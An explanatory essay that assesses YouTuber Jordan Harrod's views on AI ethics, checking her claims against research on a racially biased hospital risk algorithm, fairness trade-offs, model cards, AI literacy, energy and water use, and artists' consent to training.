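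The study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), appeared in Science, not in Nature as Harrod remembered. Nature ran a commentary a few months later that opened with the case. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint both articles in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader.

The researchers examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's medical costs the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3 percent of scores for a program that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It asked doctors to consider the other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

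If a score R measures illness H fairly, patients with the same score should be equally ill on average, whatever their race:

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white].

The scores failed this test. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Yet the scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so accurate cost predictions underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues pointed to barriers such as transport and childcare, and to discrimination and distrust in the health system.

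Harrod said that the algorithm also harmed poor people. That is plausible, but the main results compare only Black and white patients, all of them insured.

To correct the algorithm, the researchers worked with the manufacturer to have it predict an index of cost and health instead of future cost alone, still leaving race out. In the manufacturer's data on 3.7 million patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores under the original algorithm. The new index cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

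This remedy does not fit Harrod's description, because nobody gave Black patients extra points to offset the old error. Someone whose bathroom scale reads two kilograms too low can adjust it upward until it is accurate, without making it read too high. Harrod may have meant only the upward adjustment, since she also called bias a statistical term. But in the statistical sense, that adjustment removes bias instead of replacing one bias with another.

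Her broader claim is better supported. Obermeyer and colleagues trained one new model to predict costs and another to predict active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group in the first model and 26.7 percent in the second. But the second group accounted for only 12.1 percent of total costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the first. A hospital that mainly wants to control spending would therefore have a reason to choose a different model from one that wants to find the sickest patients.

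Loftus and colleagues explain a further, mathematical limit in another article in Stoyanovich and Wood's reader. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A are ill, and 32 of 100 in group B. A test flags 50 people in A, of whom 40 are ill, and 20 people in B, of whom 16 are ill. A flagged person in either group has an 80 percent chance of being ill, but the test finds 80 percent of the ill people in A and only half of those in B. The designer could flag more people in B, but flags there would then usually be less reliable. Unless the groups have equal rates of illness or the test is perfect, the designer has to decide whether it matters more that flags are equally reliable in both groups or that the test finds the same share of ill people in each.

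However, some designs are simply better. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict costs, using synthetic data based on the hospital records. One used all 150 available pieces of information, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The second model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year and selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the program.

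Past spending helps predict future spending, but between two equally ill patients, a difference in past spending may only reflect which one had better access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general version of this for models in which the extra information has a linear effect. Leaving that information out improves predictions of the true outcome if, among otherwise similar people, the information is linked to the true outcome and the substitute measure in opposite directions.

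Harrod made a 25-minute video about "woke AI", the complaint that chatbots lean too far toward political correctness. She argues that critics often misunderstand the role of training data and overlook companies' commercial motive to release products that are legally safe. She also thinks more people would support work on AI ethics if they understood what correcting a bias involves.

Chinmay Hegde, an engineering professor quoted in NYU's *'Wild west' ChatGPT has 'fundamental flaw' with left bias*, called removing bias an unsolved problem. Harrod's view implies that it has no complete solution. Her case is stronger here than in her hospital example, because Obermeyer's team could count chronic illnesses independently of the algorithm, but nobody has an equivalent measure of whether a political answer is neutral.

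### Labels for training data

When AI6P asked what AI companies should disclose, Harrod's first choice was their training data. She compared it to reading a report from a research center whose politics she knows, because she can take the center's position into account even if she disagrees with it. People could do the same with a model if they knew, for example, that most of its data was Western and in English.

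She also asks who prepared the data. Some of the early labels in ImageNet, a large collection of pictures used to train vision systems, came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small tasks. Harrod said these workers earned about five cents an image and could attach racist descriptions to pictures of Black people.

Researchers had already proposed standard documents for such information. In 2018, Sarah Holland and colleagues proposed a "nutrition label" for datasets, which would summarize their contents and origins. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards, which describe what an AI model is for, how its developers tested it and where it fails. They recommended reporting test results separately for different groups of people.

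Harrod tentatively credited this work to Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, along with Deborah Raji and Meredith Whittaker. Raji co-wrote the model card proposal and Buolamwini did not, though she and Gebru had tested how well commercial facial analysis software worked on different groups.

Harrod thinks the idea stalled because companies faced little pressure to adopt it. Academics could describe datasets they had built and shared, but companies then took over much of the field and kept their data private. OpenAI continued to publish model cards. Harrod compared these to privacy policies because someone without an academic background would struggle to get through 60 pages.

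She admitted that a simpler label would be hard to design. Few shoppers read nutrition labels, and an AI version would mainly interest the small group who already cared about AI ethics. She suggested something closer to the calorie counts on menus, which people see while they are choosing. Half-joking, she proposed printing the percentage of data "stolen from people who were uncompensated". Her interviewer suggested instead the percentage that a company could trace to licensed or public-domain sources, which the company could publish without admitting to a crime.

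Lawmakers have since put some pressure on companies to disclose their training data. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies releasing new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also requires developers of generative AI to post information about their training data. Readers can learn the main kinds of sources from such summaries, but a writer may still be unable to find out whether a model was trained on a particular book. Neither law requires the percentage that Harrod proposed.

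### AI literacy and the appeal of magic

Harrod told AI6P about a study in which people who knew less about AI were more likely to use it, partly because they thought of it as magic. She recalled the researchers concluding that companies might keep more customers if they didn't explain AI too well. Her reaction was "that's not great. But it's also true."

Her description closely matches a 2025 article in the Journal of Marketing by Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel. That article may also have prompted "Selling The Magic of AI", an early 2025 issue of her newsletter. In the introduction, which Reletter reproduces, she wrote that an article had made her angry and given her a new angle on AI literacy.

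Tully and colleagues compared data from different countries, ran six further studies, and found that people with lower AI literacy were generally more receptive to AI. These people were more likely to find AI magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities, though they didn't consider it more capable or more ethical.

Harrod said that people become more deliberate and critical in their use of AI as they learn about it. The evidence supports this claim less well than it supports the link she described. Comparing people who know more about AI with people who know less can't establish it, because the two groups may differ in other ways. To find out, researchers would have to teach some people about AI and follow what they did afterward. Being receptive to AI is also different from using it regularly, and someone who knows the tools well may find more uses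 for them.

If Harrod is right, her own teaching may make AI less attractive to her audience. That would fit with her telling MIT News in 2021 that she wanted to debunk hype and give people reasonable expectations. Her example was a small study in mice that headlines could inflate into working mind-reading technology. She told AI6P that many large AI companies would probably lose customers if they were open about their products, and that she hoped more trustworthy companies would replace them.

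When her interviewer mentioned research showing that women use AI less than men, partly for ethical reasons, Harrod added that women have less free time to experiment with it because they do more of the housework. She had looked into this for a newsletter about a laundry-folding robot. She said that household automation in the early twentieth century often created more work for women because expectations rose with it, and she thought the robot could do the same.

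### Guilt about energy use

When Harrod posts on TikTok that AI helps her, some commenters accuse her of harming the planet to brainstorm. She replies that the average user spends about an hour a day on TikTok, which she equated to about 100 ChatGPT queries. "So you could just log off TikTok," she told AI6P. She called the underlying numbers "wonky" because companies didn't publish their own. At the time, she was working with another YouTuber on a video called "Should I Feel Guilty Using AI?"

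Later in 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, and Google said a median text prompt to its Gemini model uses 0.24. At those rates, 100 queries use 24 to 34 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for about three hours.

Estimates for video are rougher. The International Energy Agency estimated that an hour of streaming in 2019 used about 77 watt-hours. The viewer's device used nearly three-quarters of that, and data centers and networks used the remaining 22 watt-hours or so. A phone needs far less power than a television, although mobile networks can use more than home broadband. An hour of TikTok therefore probably uses about as much energy as 100 short queries, as Harrod said.

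The comparison is less useful for people who use AI heavily. An AI agent that spends hours writing software may call a model hundreds of times, often with long inputs. Google's figure also leaves out the energy used to train the model.

Harrod argued more broadly that individual guilt is a poor response to climate change. She said that about 90 percent of a Westerner's carbon footprint comes from food, transport and infrastructure, and that most of the remedies, apart from eating less red meat, are matters of policy.

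Her interviewer also raised the problem that a data center in a dry part of California may compete with farms for water even if the world as a whole has enough. A low average water use per query doesn't resolve this, because the local supplier has to meet the whole site's demand. Harrod agreed that the issue was complicated. Water that evaporates from a data center falls as rain, but it may fall somewhere else, and she said that many US sites were in states with little regulation. One person giving up chatbots will hardly help a town that is short of water. The town's decision whether to allow the data center matters much more, as does the total demand that leads a company to build it.

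### Between enthusiasm and refusal

Harrod described much of her work as being "the queen of nuance". She tries to do as little harm as possible when she uses AI, and treats it as an assistive device for tasks she finds difficult. She told AI6P that, as a Black, queer and autistic woman with ADHD, she was close to being the person AI could harm most, but that she got a lot out of it.

Her weekly planning is one example. She keeps a list of the main areas of her life and the projects in each. When she tried to plan by hand, she thought faster than she could write and forgot things. Now she talks through the list for about 15 minutes and has an AI model extract the tasks from the transcript.

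She also likes that her doctor uses an AI notetaker, because it lets him talk to her without typing. She would like someone to build a version that writes notes for patients, since most people can't read a formal clinical note without training like hers. She thinks this would be especially useful to Black patients, who may have good reason to distrust the medical system and sometimes bring a relative to take notes.

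In Dropbox's *Jordan Harrod on using AI to do the work you don’t want* (July 2023), Harrod said of AI, "You collaborate with people, and you use tools." She saw no difference in kind between removing a background with AI and doing it by hand in Photoshop. She was most interested in companies that began with an existing problem, such as Parfait, which used AI to match custom wigs to Black women's skin tone and head shape.

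Harrod avoids AI-generated video partly because she doesn't think it's right to make it from other artists' work, and partly because she thinks it looks bad. If she needed a generated image, she would use a service such as Adobe Firefly, which Adobe says is trained on data it has permission to use. Her interviewer pointed out that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on images from Midjourney, another AI generator, and that an artist who used Adobe's products had complained that the company used his work without consent. Harrod replied that the most ethical option "is often still not particularly ethical".

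Harrod agrees in principle that creators should give consent, receive credit and be paid when companies train AI on their work. But she doesn't know how to get such a rule passed, or how payment for individual images would work. During training, each picture slightly changes numbers that the model uses for all its output. A new image depends on a vast number of old ones, so nobody can easily trace part of it to one artist. Paying for permission to train would avoid this problem, because the company would pay before the model produced anything. Harrod expressed interest in such licensing systems in her newsletter in August 2024.

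Harrod is skeptical that artists can solve the problem by themselves. Nightshade, for example, subtly alters pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong thing. She liked the idea but asked how many artists used it, compared with the amount of training data available.

Harrod thinks that people who object to AI over ownership can achieve more by campaigning for laws than by shouting at individual users. Audiences do put pressure on individuals, though. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘I’m mortified’* that after fans accused the YouTuber Hank Green of accidentally leaving a prompt in his work, he apologized for overusing ChatGPT and said he would produce less. Harrod explains her AI use in each newsletter, which protects her from a similar discovery but doesn't answer readers who object to the use itself.

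Those readers can use Harrod's own reasons to criticize her use of Claude. She avoids AI video because it draws on other people's art, but companies also train language models on other people's writing, and she uses Claude almost every day. In the August 2024 newsletter, she linked to a report that Anthropic, which makes Claude, was among the companies that had trained AI on thousands of YouTube videos without permission. Telling readers that she used Claude does nothing for the people whose work was used to train it.

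Harrod defends her use of AI by arguing that it matters how someone uses it to write and whether they profit from another person's work and voice. She rewrites Claude's drafts herself, which addresses copying in the finished newsletter but not concerns about the training data. On that point, she relies on the view that consumers often have no fully ethical choice.

She also warns that strict opposition to AI can become ableist, since some people rely on it for things they would otherwise struggle to do. This is a good argument against condemning every user, but a weaker one against people who decline to use AI or who want companies to build the same aids from licensed data.

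Harrod is most critical of people who reject AI and then stop paying attention to it, because they won't know what they could change. But someone can refuse to use AI and still follow it closely. Refusal may even help her cause, because she said that model cards had stalled for lack of pressure, and companies notice when they lose customers.

### Advanced AI

Harrod has said little that can be found about catastrophic risk or the control of advanced AI, and neither subject came up in the AI6P interview. The closest remark is an aside in her August 2024 newsletter, where she recommended OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o to anyone else who had been watching "what seems like all of their Alignment team slowly quit". She didn't discuss why they left or how dangerous future systems might be.
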